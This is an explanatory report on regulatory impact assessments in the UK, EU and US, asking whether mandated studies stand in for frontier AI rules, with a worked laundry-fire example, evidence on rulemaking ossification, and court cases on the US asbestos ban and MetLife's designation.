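# Regulatory impact assessments as a substitute for action on frontier AI rules

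## What is a regulatory impact assessment, and when does it replace a rule?

A regulatory impact assessment is a government's structured estimate of who would pay for a proposed rule, who would gain from it, and how it compares with other ways of dealing with the same problem. Officials normally write it before the government commits to the rule. Americans usually call it a regulatory impact analysis. The UK, the EU and the US have used these assessments for more than twenty years, on rules for products and facilities ranging from light bulbs to power stations. The same procedures now apply to rules on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

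Defenders of regulatory impact assessments see them as a check on careless law-making. Critics think they delay and weaken safety rules, and that legislators sometimes order a study to avoid passing the rule. To judge between these views, readers need to know what an assessment contains, who has to write one, and what it would mean for a study to replace a rule.

### An invented rule, step by step

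Suppose a government wants fewer fires in commercial laundries, where lint ignites inside large dryers. It is considering requiring every laundry to fit an automatic cut-off. The figures that follow are made up, but the steps are those of a UK assessment, and EU and US practice is similar.

Officials first describe the problem and explain why it will not solve itself. A laundry owner bears some of the damage from a fire, but so do the people in the flats upstairs, and the owner has little reason to spend money on their behalf. Departments often mix the remedy they already favour into their description of the problem. In its opinion *Planning Committees* (2026), the Regulatory Policy Committee, which rates UK government assessments, passed a department's problem statement but noted that some of its "problems" were really objectives or design principles.

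The analyst next sets the baseline, a forecast of what would happen without the rule. The country has 2,000 laundries, and 500 of them already have the cut-off or will soon fit one because insurers give a discount for it. Their spending and avoided fires are not effects of the rule, and counting them would overstate both costs and benefits by a third. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC case histories counterfactuals* (2020) has a section on this kind of voluntary action. The same issue arises with AI, since the leading developers already run some of the tests that a rule might require.

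The other 1,500 laundries have 60 fires a year, each costing £50,000 on average. A cut-off costs £4,000 to install and £200 a year to maintain, and it prevents half of the fires. Officials now need options, including at least one that involves no regulation. They propose an information campaign, a rule for the 600 largest laundries (which have 40 of the 60 fires) and a rule for all 1,500. Adding weak alternatives to a preferred option is risky in the UK, where insufficient consideration of options is a reason to rate an assessment unfit for purpose, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC Case Histories Options* (2025).

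Officials then put money values on whatever they can. The rule for all 1,500 laundries costs £6 million at the start and £0.3 million a year after that, and it saves £1.5 million a year in fire damage. Effects that are hard to price, such as the fright of the people upstairs or a hospital's week without clean sheets, are described in words, with some indication of scale. Similarly, under the European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025), analysts should assess significant impacts qualitatively and, if possible, quantitatively.

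Costs come early and benefits late, so the two need a common footing. Discounting supplies it by giving less weight to money the further off it lies. At 3.5% a year, long the standard rate in the UK Treasury's appraisal manual, the Green Book, £1.2 million in ten years' time counts as about £0.85 million today. Net present value is the sum of all discounted benefits minus all discounted costs. For the full rule over ten years, in millions of pounds:

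NPV = −6.0 + (1.5 − 0.3)/1.035 + (1.5 − 0.3)/1.035² + … + (1.5 − 0.3)/1.035¹⁰ ≈ −6.0 + 10.0 = 4.0

The same sum for each option gives this:

| Option | Cost at the start | Yearly upkeep | Fires prevented a year | Net present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information campaign | £0.2m | none | 3 | £1.0m |
| Cut-off in the 600 largest laundries | £2.4m | £0.12m | 20 | £4.9m |
| Cut-off in all 1,500 laundries | £6.0m | £0.3m | 30 | £4.0m |

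The narrower rule has the higher net benefit, although it allows ten more fires a year. Extending the cut-off to the 900 smaller laundries costs about £0.9 million more over the decade than the damage it averts. A minister might well accept these figures and still think that preventing a hundred fires, and a lot of fright that the calculation leaves out, is worth £0.9 million.

The last step on paper is the sensitivity test, in which analysts change the inputs they trust least. If the cut-off prevents only a quarter of the fires, the full rule loses £2.3 million while the narrower one still gains £0.8 million. Analysts can also use break-even analysis to work out how effective the device must be for the full rule's benefits to cover its costs. In this case, it must prevent about 34% of fires. Real assessments have the same structure with bigger numbers. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Ecodesign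 for lighting products* lists an overall net present value of £784.8 million for one set of UK rules, £399.9 million of it for business.

Somebody outside the team then reads the document. The three systems differ considerably in how much that reader can do about a bad one.

### Who must do what

UK departments use the government's *Better Regulation Framework* (2023), which is guidance to officials, so the duty to assess is administrative, not statutory. If a department prefers a regulation that would cost or save business more than £10 million a year, it writes an early "options assessment" for the Regulatory Policy Committee and later lays a final assessment before Parliament with the legislation. The framework has exclusions, including for court judgments and international obligations, and does not cover rules that independent regulators make themselves.

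The laundry rule, at about £1 million a year, would need only a short estimate showing that its cost was small. It would lose that exemption if it were introduced as a bill. A bill with little immediate cost may contain an enabling power, a clause that lets ministers make detailed rules later, and those rules may be expensive. A frontier AI bill could easily follow this pattern.

The Regulatory Policy Committee rates an options assessment green or red. A red rating does not stop the rule. The department can do more work, or it can go to ministers with the committee's concerns attached, and ministers decide collectively. The committee aims to give its opinion within 30 working days. If it first warns the department that a red rating is likely, the process takes about 30 more working days, or roughly three months in all. In an emergency, ministers can agree to go ahead and supply the analysis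 afterwards. Departments do not always wait for the committee's opinion, even when no emergency is on record. *RPC statement* (2026) concerns regulations on biodiversity and planning. The environment department submitted its assessment on 11 June 2026 and laid the regulations before Parliament on 13 July, while the committee was still working on its opinion.

The UK system does give statutory force to some reviews after a regulation takes effect, and many regulations must by law be reviewed within five years. Gibson (2026), the committee's chair, reported in *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations* that forty of these reviews were overdue in November 2026. Departments can therefore neglect a legal duty while routinely carrying out impact assessments, which are only an administrative requirement. A study that a legislature orders by a set deadline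 could be late too.

In the EU, the duty to assess comes from a 2016 agreement between the European Parliament, the Council (where the member states' governments sit) and the Commission, which drafts EU laws. The Commission promised assessments for initiatives with significant economic, environmental or social impacts, and the European Commission's *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2021) set out how to do them. The Council of the EU's *Handling of impact assessments within the Council* (2026) records that only 38 of the Commission's 116 proposals under the ordinary legislative procedure in 2025 came with an assessment, against an average of 47% since 2014. The Commission's reasons for leaving one out included narrow scope, the lack of any alternative option, and urgency. The same report covers a November 2025 judgment in a case Amazon brought over its treatment under the Digital Services Act.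 The EU's General Court observed that the legislature does not need an assessment in every circumstance and that an assessment never binds it. Parliament and the Council may also assess their own major amendments, but the Council has never done so. As a result, a law can end up very different from the text the Commission assessed.

The European Commission's reviewer, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, has more power than its British counterpart. According to the Commission's *What it does*, the Board has nine full-time members, four of them from outside the Commission. An initiative that comes with an assessment needs a positive opinion from the Board, with or without reservations, before it can go forward for adoption. After two negative opinions, only a Vice-President can put the file to the full college of Commissioners. The Board has had little power over proposals that came without an assessment.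 In *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (April 2026), the Commission undertook to send it a wider range of files.

Presidential orders govern American practice. Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of 1981 required agencies to regulate only where benefits outweighed costs. Bill Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which is still in force. Agencies send their significant draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office. They must include a full analysis of costs and benefits for "economically significant" rules, which include those with an annual effect of $100 million or more. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) shows this label beside each entry. Circular A-4 sets out the method for the analysis.

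Agencies must follow the order because they answer to the President. It gives outsiders no right to sue, though courts can strike down a rule on other grounds if the agency's reasoning is bad enough. OIRA is the strongest of the three reviewers. An agency ordinarily cannot publish a rule until the review is over, OIRA can send the draft back, and the President settles any remaining dispute. The order does not apply to Congress, which can pass a statute on AI without any such analysis.

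The Trump administration has changed the American system since January 2025. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) brings historically independent agencies under OIRA review. Another White House order introduced a "ten-for-one rule", under which agencies must identify ten existing regulations to eliminate for each new one. It also revoked the 2023 edition of Circular A-4 and restored the 2003 edition, which uses discount rates of 3% and 7% where the 2023 edition mostly used 2%. This lowers the estimated benefits of rules that prevent distant harms. Preventing a $100 million harm thirty years from now is worth about $55 million today at 2%, $41 million at 3% and $13 million at 7%.

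### The case for doing it

The best argument for impact assessments is that a department gets the credit for making a rule, while businesses, consumers and public services bear costs that never appear in the department's own budget. *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) bases its proposals for the UK on this problem of incentives. It cites survey figures in which the smallest firms spend around eighteen times as much time per employee on compliance as medium-sized ones. Unless an estimate is required, it may be nobody's job to notice such burdens. Established companies can even profit from a rule that writes their existing methods into law, and the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How the Better Regulation Framework promotes competition to deliver affordable prices* (2026) warns that such rules are particularly harmful to radical newcomers.

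Assessments can also help a rule to survive. When the Commission proposed a directive on marine biodiversity without one, several member states told the Council that comparing the options first might have led to a different proposal, or to none at all. The Council of the EU reports that the missing analysis added to their doubts about whether the directive was proportionate. Assessment also protects existing rules, as well as restraining new ones. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, object that the Trump administration has told agencies to repeal or pare back regulations according to whether a statute requires them, without regard to what the public gains or loses. People who want strict safety rules have reason to share that objection.

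All of this assumes that the assessments are competent. In *RPC examines how the quality of Government analysis has changed over time* (2025), the Regulatory Policy Committee reviewed its opinions on 174 assessments since 2020 and called the trend in quality "a disappointing decline". A poor assessment can still take months, and it reveals very little.

### Assessments that companies write

The phrase "impact assessment" has two meanings in AI policy that are often confused. A regulatory impact assessment is a government's assessment of a rule, whereas an algorithmic impact assessment is a company's assessment of its own system. The company describes what the system is for, whom it might harm, and what the company will do about that harm. The risk assessments that frontier developers carry out on new models are a related kind of company assessment.

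*Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the AI policy writer Dean Ball, criticizes company-written impact assessments. It focuses on state bills modelled on civil rights law, especially Colorado's SB 205, which required them from developers and from businesses that use AI in important decisions. Ball grants that they make some sense for a bank that trains a narrow model to score loan applicants. The training data may reflect past discrimination in the bank's lending, and the project is already slow and costly, so a little more paperwork does little harm.

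He then imagines a dentist who tries a general-purpose model on some forms and within a minute has a new billing system, a pricing model and a plan to reorganise the practice. The law requires the dentist to state the model's purpose and intended uses in advance, but the dentist can only discover them by trying the model in the business, which isn't allowed until they are stated. One reader commented on the essay that a dentist in that position should not deploy the system at all, which seems a fair answer to the example, though not to the whole argument.

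This dispute is about what a rule should contain. A law that requires companies to assess their models is itself a rule, and the dentist's lost afternoons are the kind of cost that a regulatory impact assessment is meant to count. Ball's essay isn't evidence for or against the claim that governments' own analysis obstructs AI rules.

### A test for substitution

A mandated study is a report or assessment that a law or an executive order requires. It counts as a substitute for a rule if a concrete rule was under consideration, lawmakers or officials chose the study instead, and nothing required anyone to act on the findings.

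"Concrete" means that a reader could tell who would have had to do what. A bill, draft regulation, amendment or detailed published proposal qualifies, but a minister's speech about the need for action does not. If a bill obliges laundries to fit cut-offs, and a committee replaces that clause with one requiring a report on dryer fires in eighteen months, the report is a substitute for the rule. If the new clause also obliges the minister to require cut-offs should the report find more than 50 fires a year, it is a conditional rule, because the findings can trigger a requirement. If nobody had drafted anything about dryers before the report, it displaces nothing and may well be the first step towards a rule.

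Many complaints about impact assessments concern something other than substitution. The cut-off clause might stay in the bill but be delayed two years while an assessment is done. The assessment might lead ministers to exempt the 900 smaller laundries. Whether that weakens or improves the rule depends on whether the numbers were sound and how much the unpriced harms matter, so anyone who says the rule was weakened has to show why. Or ministers might read a bad result and drop the idea. The analysis has then blocked a rule, perhaps rightly, but nobody has presented a study as action. Quite often the assessment simply accompanies the law. The UK government introduced its *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) with assessments that the Regulatory Policy Committee had rated fit for purpose.

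The test identifies cases where an assessment took the place of a rule, but it doesn't establish why the rule failed. A clause on laundry cut-offs may have been three votes short before anyone suggested a report, in which case its supporters got some consolation from the report but lost nothing by it. To show that the assessment was responsible, one needs evidence that the rule would probably have passed without it, such as vote counts, earlier drafts, or what the people involved said at the time. Elections, lobbying, a change of minister and pressure from abroad also stop rules, often while an assessment is pending.

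## How often does required analysis slow or change rules?

A single late rule isn't enough to show that its assessment caused the delay, because an election or a lawsuit may also have held it up. Studies of many rules provide somewhat better evidence. Most of the ones that measure delay are American, and they test the law professor Thomas McGarity's 1992 claim that US rulemaking had "ossified". McGarity argued that since the mid-1970s, courts, presidents and Congress had placed so many demands on agencies that they took far too long over rules, abandoned proposals halfway, resorted to informal guidance or failed to regulate at all.

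McGarity laid most of the blame for the delay on judges. Under "hard look" review, a court can strike down a rule that the agency has explained poorly, so agencies work hard to build a record that will survive a lawsuit. He ranked White House review, which requires cost-benefit analysis, as the second cause. So even if the ossification thesis is right, impact assessments account for only some of the delay.

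### Forty years at the Department of the Interior

Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, compared rulemaking before and after McGarity's turning point. They studied the Department of the Interior, which regulates endangered species, grazing, mining and protests in national parks, because it had existed throughout the period. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) were founded only in 1970. US agencies normally publish a proposed rule, take public comments and then publish a final rule. Yackee and Yackee found 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules from 1950 to 1990, matched proposals to final rules, and split the data at the end of 1975.

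| | 1950–75 | 1976–90 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | nearly 89% | nearly 88% |
| Final within about 200 days of proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
| Final within one year | about 90% | about 65% |
| Time for 90% to become final | about one year | about two years |

The three rows on timing leave out proposals that the department dropped. Agencies were no more likely to abandon a proposal in the later period, and they issued over 50% more rules a year. But they did slow down, which Yackee and Yackee call the strongest evidence in their data for a change in the character of rulemaking.

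The number of rules mostly seems to have followed what Congress wanted. The Fish and Wildlife Service increased its output by more than 170%, largely because the Endangered Species Act of 1973 had given it a large new job. The Bureau of Indian Affairs proposed 28% fewer rules while its budget was shrinking and Congress had lost interest in it. Speed also varied by subject. After 1974, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished slightly under 60% of its endangered species rules within a year of proposing them, compared with virtually all of its other rules. Endangered species rules depend on difficult scientific evidence and are often politically charged, and the figures don't show how much each factor contributes to the delay.

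An earlier paper, Yackee and Yackee's *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), covered the whole federal government from 1983 to 2006 and reported that its results "largely disconfirm" the thesis. The law professor Cary Coglianese described the method in The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012). The statistical model covered 14,495 rules and controlled for factors such as departmental budgets and legal deadlines. Rules that went through White House review were completed faster than others, as were rules subject to three other procedural requirements. Review was associated with extra delay only for the minority of rules that were still unfinished after about 21 months.

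Reviewed rules may move faster because they matter more to the administration, not because review speeds them up. The White House reviews the rules it considers significant, and a president's appointees presumably push hardest for those. It is harder to model how badly a department's head wants a particular rule than to model the department's budget. The researchers similarly guess that agencies pay more attention to the rules that get reviewed.

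Coglianese lists several earlier studies that also found little ossification. One study of 150 EPA rules found almost no link between White House review and how long the rules took to make. Another compared US states with different procedures and found that party politics explained the pace of rulemaking better than the procedures did.

The predicted paralysis did not appear, perhaps partly because courts sent back fewer decisions than expected. A judge on the federal appeals court in Washington estimated that the court sent back 22% of challenged decisions, where ossification scholars had suggested 60%, and many of the returned decisions needed only a better explanation. Informal guidance was also a poor substitute for a rule, since courts defer to it less. None of the eleven Interior Department regulators whom Yackee and Yackee interviewed in 2010 regarded the two as interchangeable. Several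 said drafts could sit in the department's legal office for months or years because its lawyers put litigation first, a delay unrelated to cost-benefit analysis.

### What the tests miss

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied in the same issue of the journal, arguing that the thesis had only ever been about high-stakes, controversial rules, the hundred or so a year that count as economically significant. Thousands of routine rules go through without trouble, and they dominate the average. This narrows McGarity's claim a good deal, but the claim still covers the rules that matter here, since any serious federal rule on frontier AI would probably be economically significant.

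The evidence on those hundred rules is mixed. The 2010 study found that economically significant rules were no more prone to delay than other rules. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* argues from broader data that ossification is "hardly a government-wide problem", but that doesn't rule out a problem confined to a hundred rules a year. Pierce says every study of such rules has found strong evidence of ossification, but concedes that most of those studies looked at only one rule or a handful.

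Pierce's objection about timing is harder to answer. The Interior study measured time only from the published proposal. Pierce cites a study by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution, in which the agency took about four years to reach a proposal and another year and a half to finish. He applies that ratio to the Interior rules and concludes that most of them really took six to eight years. The comparison is weak, because a rule on duck hunting doesn't require the years of emissions data that a rule on air pollution does. But he is right that the study leaves out work done before the proposal, and this matters more for impact assessments than for most other procedures. An agency drafts its cost-benefit analysis before it publishes the proposal, so measuring from the proposal misses most of that work. Yackee and Yackee admit that they couldn't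 see this stage. Their 2010 paper did rerun the analysis from the date of an agency's advance notice, an early announcement that it is considering a rule, and got similar results, but many rules never have one.

Rules that an agency never proposes are an even bigger problem. Suppose an agency has ideas for 100 rules. Eighty are easy and take nine months each, and twenty are hard and take five years each, so the average is 1.6 years. A new analytical requirement then adds a year to every hard rule, and the agency, expecting the delay, drops fifteen of the twenty before proposing them. It now finishes 85 rules in an average of about 1.1 years. The agency looks faster, although the requirement has prevented fifteen important rules and slowed the other five. If the agency uses the time it saves to finish fifteen more easy rules, it also produces as many rules as before.

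Counting published rules cannot exclude this possibility. McGarity told the two researchers over dinner that he was claiming rulemaking is worse than it should be, not worse than it was, and they replied in print that such a claim may not be testable. They did look for signs of unmet demand, and found that support for government involvement declined through the 1970s on an index of American public opinion. This suggests that voters weren't demanding many more rules than they got. It is some reassurance about the total number of rules, but little evidence about whether the missing rules were the important ones.

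Pierce also disputes the study's use of 1975 as the dividing line. He argues that courts had burdened rulemaking well before then and that Supreme Court decisions in 1973 and 1978 eased that burden, so the study compared one ossified period with another. He would prefer to compare rulemaking before and after 1906, when Congress first combined mandatory procedures with court review. He points to the steamboat inspectors of the 1850s, who introduced their safety rules within five years. But American government changed in so many other ways over that time that the comparison could hardly isolate the effect of procedure.

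### How long major rules take

*Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined 16 major or otherwise significant rules from four agencies. Measured from when the agencies started work, the rules took just over four years on average, and ranged from about one year to nearly fourteen. The average was just over one year at the Securities and Exchange Commission (the financial regulator), just over three at the Department of Transportation, five and a half at the EPA, and seven at the Food and Drug Administration.

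The Commission's rules were the only ones outside OIRA's review, but comparing them with the other agencies' rules is a weak test of that review's effect because the subject matter also differed. The Commission's rules dealt with matters like mutual fund reporting and electronic shareholder forums, which didn't require establishing a safe level of exposure. With four rules per agency, the sample is also too small to support strong conclusions, and GAO warns that it isn't representative.

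The auditors also wanted to know how much of the time went on required analysis, but the agencies couldn't tell them because none routinely recorded staff hours for each rule. Officials said that the 2003 edition of Circular A-4, the White House's guide to cost-benefit analysis, had sometimes taken a while to learn but mostly matched what they already did. They said two older statutes, one on paperwork and one on small businesses, were more burdensome. This is only the officials' word, but it is unusually direct evidence, and it doesn't suggest that the economic analysis was the main burden.

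Workplace safety rules take longer. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) timed the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. They took 93 months on average, and only 39 of those months came after the proposal. The fastest took 15 months and the slowest about 19 years. The average was 70 months for standards finished in the 1980s, 118 for the 1990s, and 91 for the 2000s. Experts and officials blamed growing procedural requirements, but also strict court review and changes in the agency's priorities. In one case, work on one standard pulled staff away from several others.

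A statute or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and those nine took about 55 months on average. The other 49 must have averaged about 100. OSHA could evidently work nearly twice as fast when it had a deadline. Part of the difference may come from lighter procedure, since Congress exempted at least three of the nine from some of the usual steps, and Congress may also set deadlines for easier subjects. Still, a gap of nearly four years suggests that much of the usual delay is a matter of priority. According to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*, GAO's Revae Moran told a Senate hearing that a quarter of the standards had taken ten years or more, and that in some cases her office couldn't tell why.

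### What happens to drafts at OIRA

OIRA rarely refuses a rule outright. *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* (Dudley, 2022) reports that agencies withdraw about 6% of the rules they submit and that OIRA returns under 1%. A withdrawal doesn't necessarily mean the analysis failed, because the agency may send a revised draft later, or a new administration may not want to continue its predecessor's rule.

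Changes are far more common than withdrawals. Ballotpedia (2022) counted 45 completed reviews in September 2022, a fairly ordinary month. OIRA passed nine drafts unchanged and 32 with changes, and agencies withdrew three. Of the 12 rules in GAO's 2009 audit that went through OIRA, ten changed, but only about half of those had changes to the text of the regulation itself. OIRA also gathers comments from other departments during its review, so an edit may reflect an objection from the Treasury, for example, rather than the cost-benefit analysis. GAO found that agencies did not consistently record who had asked for which changes.

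The formal review is also short by the standards of rulemaking. Christopher DeMuth and Douglas Ginsburg, who had both run OIRA, put the average at 16 days in 1986. Yackee and Yackee calculated 44 days for proposed rules under Ronald Reagan and 48 under George H. W. Bush. But OIRA can also cause delay outside formal review. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) identifies two ways, informal involvement before the review starts and the time agencies spend preparing to defend themselves, and notes that there are no data on either. If an agency spends an extra year on its analysis because it fears OIRA's review, the figures above don't include that year.

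### Does the analysis change the decision?

A slow analysis might still be worth doing if it led to better rules. Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock surveyed the evidence in 2008 and concluded that economic analysis had had little effect on American regulation. In 2012, Jerry Ellig and co-authors gave it slightly more credit, concluding that analysis rarely if ever determines a decision, occasionally changes something important in it, and more often changes something small. They also scored the analyses behind major rules proposed under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and found that conservative-leaning agencies tended to produce better ones under Obama and liberal-leaning agencies under Bush. This is probably because an agency close to the president's priorities can get its rule through with a weaker analysis.

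Timing explains some of this. Caroline Cecot and Hahn noted in 2020 that some agencies produce the analysis only after they have settled the rule. An analysis written that late can neither improve nor delay the decision, although it may still delay publication. It is therefore hard to argue that the impact assessment for a given rule was both paperwork after the fact and a cause of government paralysis.

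In Europe, too, member states or the European Parliament have often named the option they want before the Commission's analysts begin, as Bucher and Golberg observe in *Better regulation in the EU needs a fresh start*. Golberg used to run the Commission's better regulation work.

### The European and British figures

According to Bucher and Golberg, about 60% of Commission proposals under the ordinary legislative procedure have come with an impact assessment in recent years. The Council's average since 2014, given earlier, is lower at 47%, evidently because the two counts differ in period or in what they include. During the Covid pandemic the share fell to 5%. None of the eight "omnibus" packages of 2025, which amended existing laws to simplify them, had an impact assessment, and the European Ombudsman criticized the Commission for claiming urgency without justifying it.

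The Regulatory Scrutiny Board gives a negative opinion on about 40% of the assessments that reach it. It twice rejected the assessment for the corporate due diligence directive, which requires large companies to look for human rights and environmental abuses in their supply chains. The Commission proposed the directive anyway, and it became law in 2024.

The Board's doubts came up again in February 2025, when the Commission proposed to postpone parts of that directive and scale back a related one on company reporting. The Board had let the reporting directive through with reservations, and the proposal addressed problems the Board had raised, including the burden on small firms and mismatched size thresholds between the laws. By then businesses were demanding the same changes, so the Board's influence is hard to gauge.

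The quality of assessments is uneven even on basic economics. Saravakos (2026), in *Speed Over Substance*, reports that 62.3% of the assessments for directives issued between 2022 and 2024 described economic impacts. He concludes that around 40% of regulations are adopted without systematic evaluation. This is an overstatement, because his percentages are consistent with a sample of about 61 assessments, and an assessment may skip one heading and cover others well. According to the Board's own figures, which Bucher and Golberg cite, only 40% of assessments estimate costs fully, and fewer estimate benefits fully.

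The Regulatory Policy Committee's totals for the UK cover the quality of assessments, not how long a rule took or whether the department changed it. The committee's figure of about three months for an assessment with problems is short compared with the years in the American figures, but it excludes the time a department spends writing the assessment, where most of any delay would occur.

### Reading cause into the figures

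In each of these systems, officials choose which rules to attempt, and often which ones to assess. OIRA's 6% withdrawal rate covers only drafts that an agency thought worth submitting. A harsher OIRA could even have a lower rate, if agencies learned not to submit ambitious drafts. In the EU, selection can instead exaggerate the delay from assessments. The Commission skips the assessment when a proposal is urgent, and urgent proposals tend to move quickly, so a simple comparison would find that assessed laws took longer even if the assessments had added no time.

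The case studies that made ossification famous also have a selection problem, because scholars wrote about rules that had gone badly. Yackee and Yackee accept that procedure may have delayed some well-known rules for years, but they object to treating those rules as typical. They have the stronger argument on that point, since most American rules make it through the process. Their data are much weaker evidence about the few large, contested rules that Pierce has in mind, and weakest about rules that agencies did not dare to propose.

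A cleaner test would compare rules just above and just below the $100 million threshold at which an agency must do a full analysis, since those rules should be alike in most other ways. But agencies can trim a rule to stay under the threshold or split it in two, and those that do are probably the ones with the most to fear from the analysis.

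## By what routes has analysis blocked or weakened safety rules?

The five cases here show four routes by which analysis can stop or weaken a large, contested rule. A court can strike down a rule because the analysis behind it is poor. A government can keep postponing a rule when the analysis of it is unfavorable. An industry can commission its own forecasts and use them to get the rule's text changed. A government can also adopt a general presumption against new rules, so that its officials rarely propose one.

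### Court veto: the asbestos ban

In 1979 the EPA announced that it might act against asbestos, which causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases. It planned to use the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, and its lawyers saw asbestos as the test case for that law. In 1989 the agency banned almost all asbestos products, in three stages. Manufacturers sued, and on 18 October 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban.

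The Toxic Substances Control Act let the EPA restrict a chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk", but only by the "least burdensome" means that would deal with the risk. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), Judge Smith held that the agency therefore had to start with the mildest option and work out the costs and benefits of each step before it could reach a ban. The EPA had compared only two outcomes, no further regulation and a complete end to asbestos manufacture. The five bans it considered differed only in their dates, and it had never calculated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls would save.

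The EPA estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting, at a cost of $450–800 million. That is roughly $2–5 million per life, but the average hid huge differences between products. Smith picked out these figures from the agency's own analysis:

| Banned product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263m | $6–8m |
| Paper products | 0.6 | $4–5m | $7–8m |
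| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181m | $14–54m |
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227m | $43–76m |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34m | $72–106m |

These five groups account for about $410–710 million of the cost but only 39 of the lives saved. If the EPA calculated all its figures on the same basis, everything else it banned cost less than $100 million. That included brakes and similar products, which accounted for more than 100 of the lives saved, so banning those products alone would have cost less than $1 million per life.

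Smith wrote that the judges would have been tempted to uphold that part if the manufacturers had disputed only the figures on exposure and cost. But the EPA had not studied whether asbestos-free replacement brakes would stop older cars as effectively as asbestos ones, although a report it had commissioned raised that doubt. It had also declined to assess the cancer risk from asbestos substitutes such as PVC pipe, which is made from a known carcinogen.

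Some of the EPA's choices damaged its case. It counted the lives saved over only thirteen years and treated all later ones as "unquantified benefits". Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, so a twenty-year-old starting work would still have been at risk more than thirty years after the calculation stopped. The court refused to let the agency use such large uncounted benefits to justify any cost, however high. It also objected that the EPA had adopted a new method of estimating exposure after the hearings closed, when nobody outside the agency could challenge it. That method raised the estimated benefits by more than a third.

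Rothschild's *Unreasonable Risk* (2023) makes the best case that cost-benefit analysis was not to blame for the failure of the EPA's asbestos ban. Drawing on the agency's archives, Rothschild describes the EPA's long dispute with the Office of Management and Budget, OIRA's parent body, over whether the EPA or OSHA should deal with asbestos. The EPA also refused to put figures on many of the health benefits. Rothschild argues that it could have justified the ban on cost-benefit grounds with information it already had.

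The figures for brakes support that view. But better benefit estimates would not have met the court's demand that the agency cost every milder alternative. The EPA had already spent ten years on the rule and could reasonably fear that a second attempt would take just as long. Still, the court had sent the ban back for reconsideration, so the agency was free to try again, perhaps with brakes alone. It didn't, and according to Rothschild it never again used the original law to try to ban a chemical already on the market. The decades of inaction after the court stopped the 1989 rule were partly the agency's own choice.

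Congress finally changed the law in 2016, largely because the chemical industry had come to want uniform federal rules that would override state laws. By the 2010s the states had more than 1,100 laws on chemical harms. Democrats agreed to expand the federal override in return for a provision that forbids the EPA to consider cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable.

The EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) then banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos still imported. The agency valued the cancers the rule would prevent at about $3,000 a year with a 7% discount rate, or $6,000 with 3%. The estimated cost to chlorine manufacturers was $34–43 million a year at 7%. At 3%, it ranged from a cost of $7 million to a saving of $1 million, because some replacement equipment uses less electricity. The EPA left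 several products and all non-cancer diseases out of the benefits, and it expected cleaner air to be worth millions more. Even so, the rule seems very unlikely to have passed the 1991 test.

The benefits were so small partly because the ban came so late. American consumption of raw asbestos had already fallen to less than 0.1% of its early-1970s peak, and the EPA expected the last chlorine plants to convert eventually without a rule. Much of the market disappeared anyway, so the 1989 estimate of 148 to 202 lives can't be read as the number of deaths caused by the court's decision.

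The new asbestos ban has survived, though no court has approved its reasoning. In November 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to it. Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, found that neither the industry groups nor the union and health groups had shown standing, the legal right to bring the case. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls the ban the first on asbestos under the Act to survive a challenge on appeal. Two months earlier, the same court had struck down the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*, reports that the judges found legal errors and a lack of substantial evidence. Courts can still strike down the EPA's rules, even though cost is no longer part of the decision about risk.

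### Court veto: MetLife

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators. The council can designate a nonbank company for stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve if its financial distress could threaten the American economy. In December 2014 the council voted 9–1 to designate MetLife, the largest life insurer in the US. A federal judge cancelled the designation on 30 March 2016.

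The court struck down MetLife's designation on two grounds, and the council's failure to consider the costs was only the second. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Collyer (2016) first found that the council had departed from its own published guidance. The council had said it would assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, but it assumed MetLife's distress and considered only the consequences. It had also said it would show that the damage to the economy would be severe, but it added up other firms' exposure to MetLife without estimating their actual losses. An agency may change its policy if it explains why, but the council insisted that nothing had changed. Collyer held that this unexplained departure alone made the process "fatally flawed". Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016) opened with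 the missing analysis of vulnerability.

The council argued that the statute required it to consider risk but did not require a cost-benefit analysis. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court held that an agency told to regulate where "appropriate" could not ignore cost. MetLife had also argued that billions of dollars in new regulatory costs could make it more likely to fail, and the council never responded.

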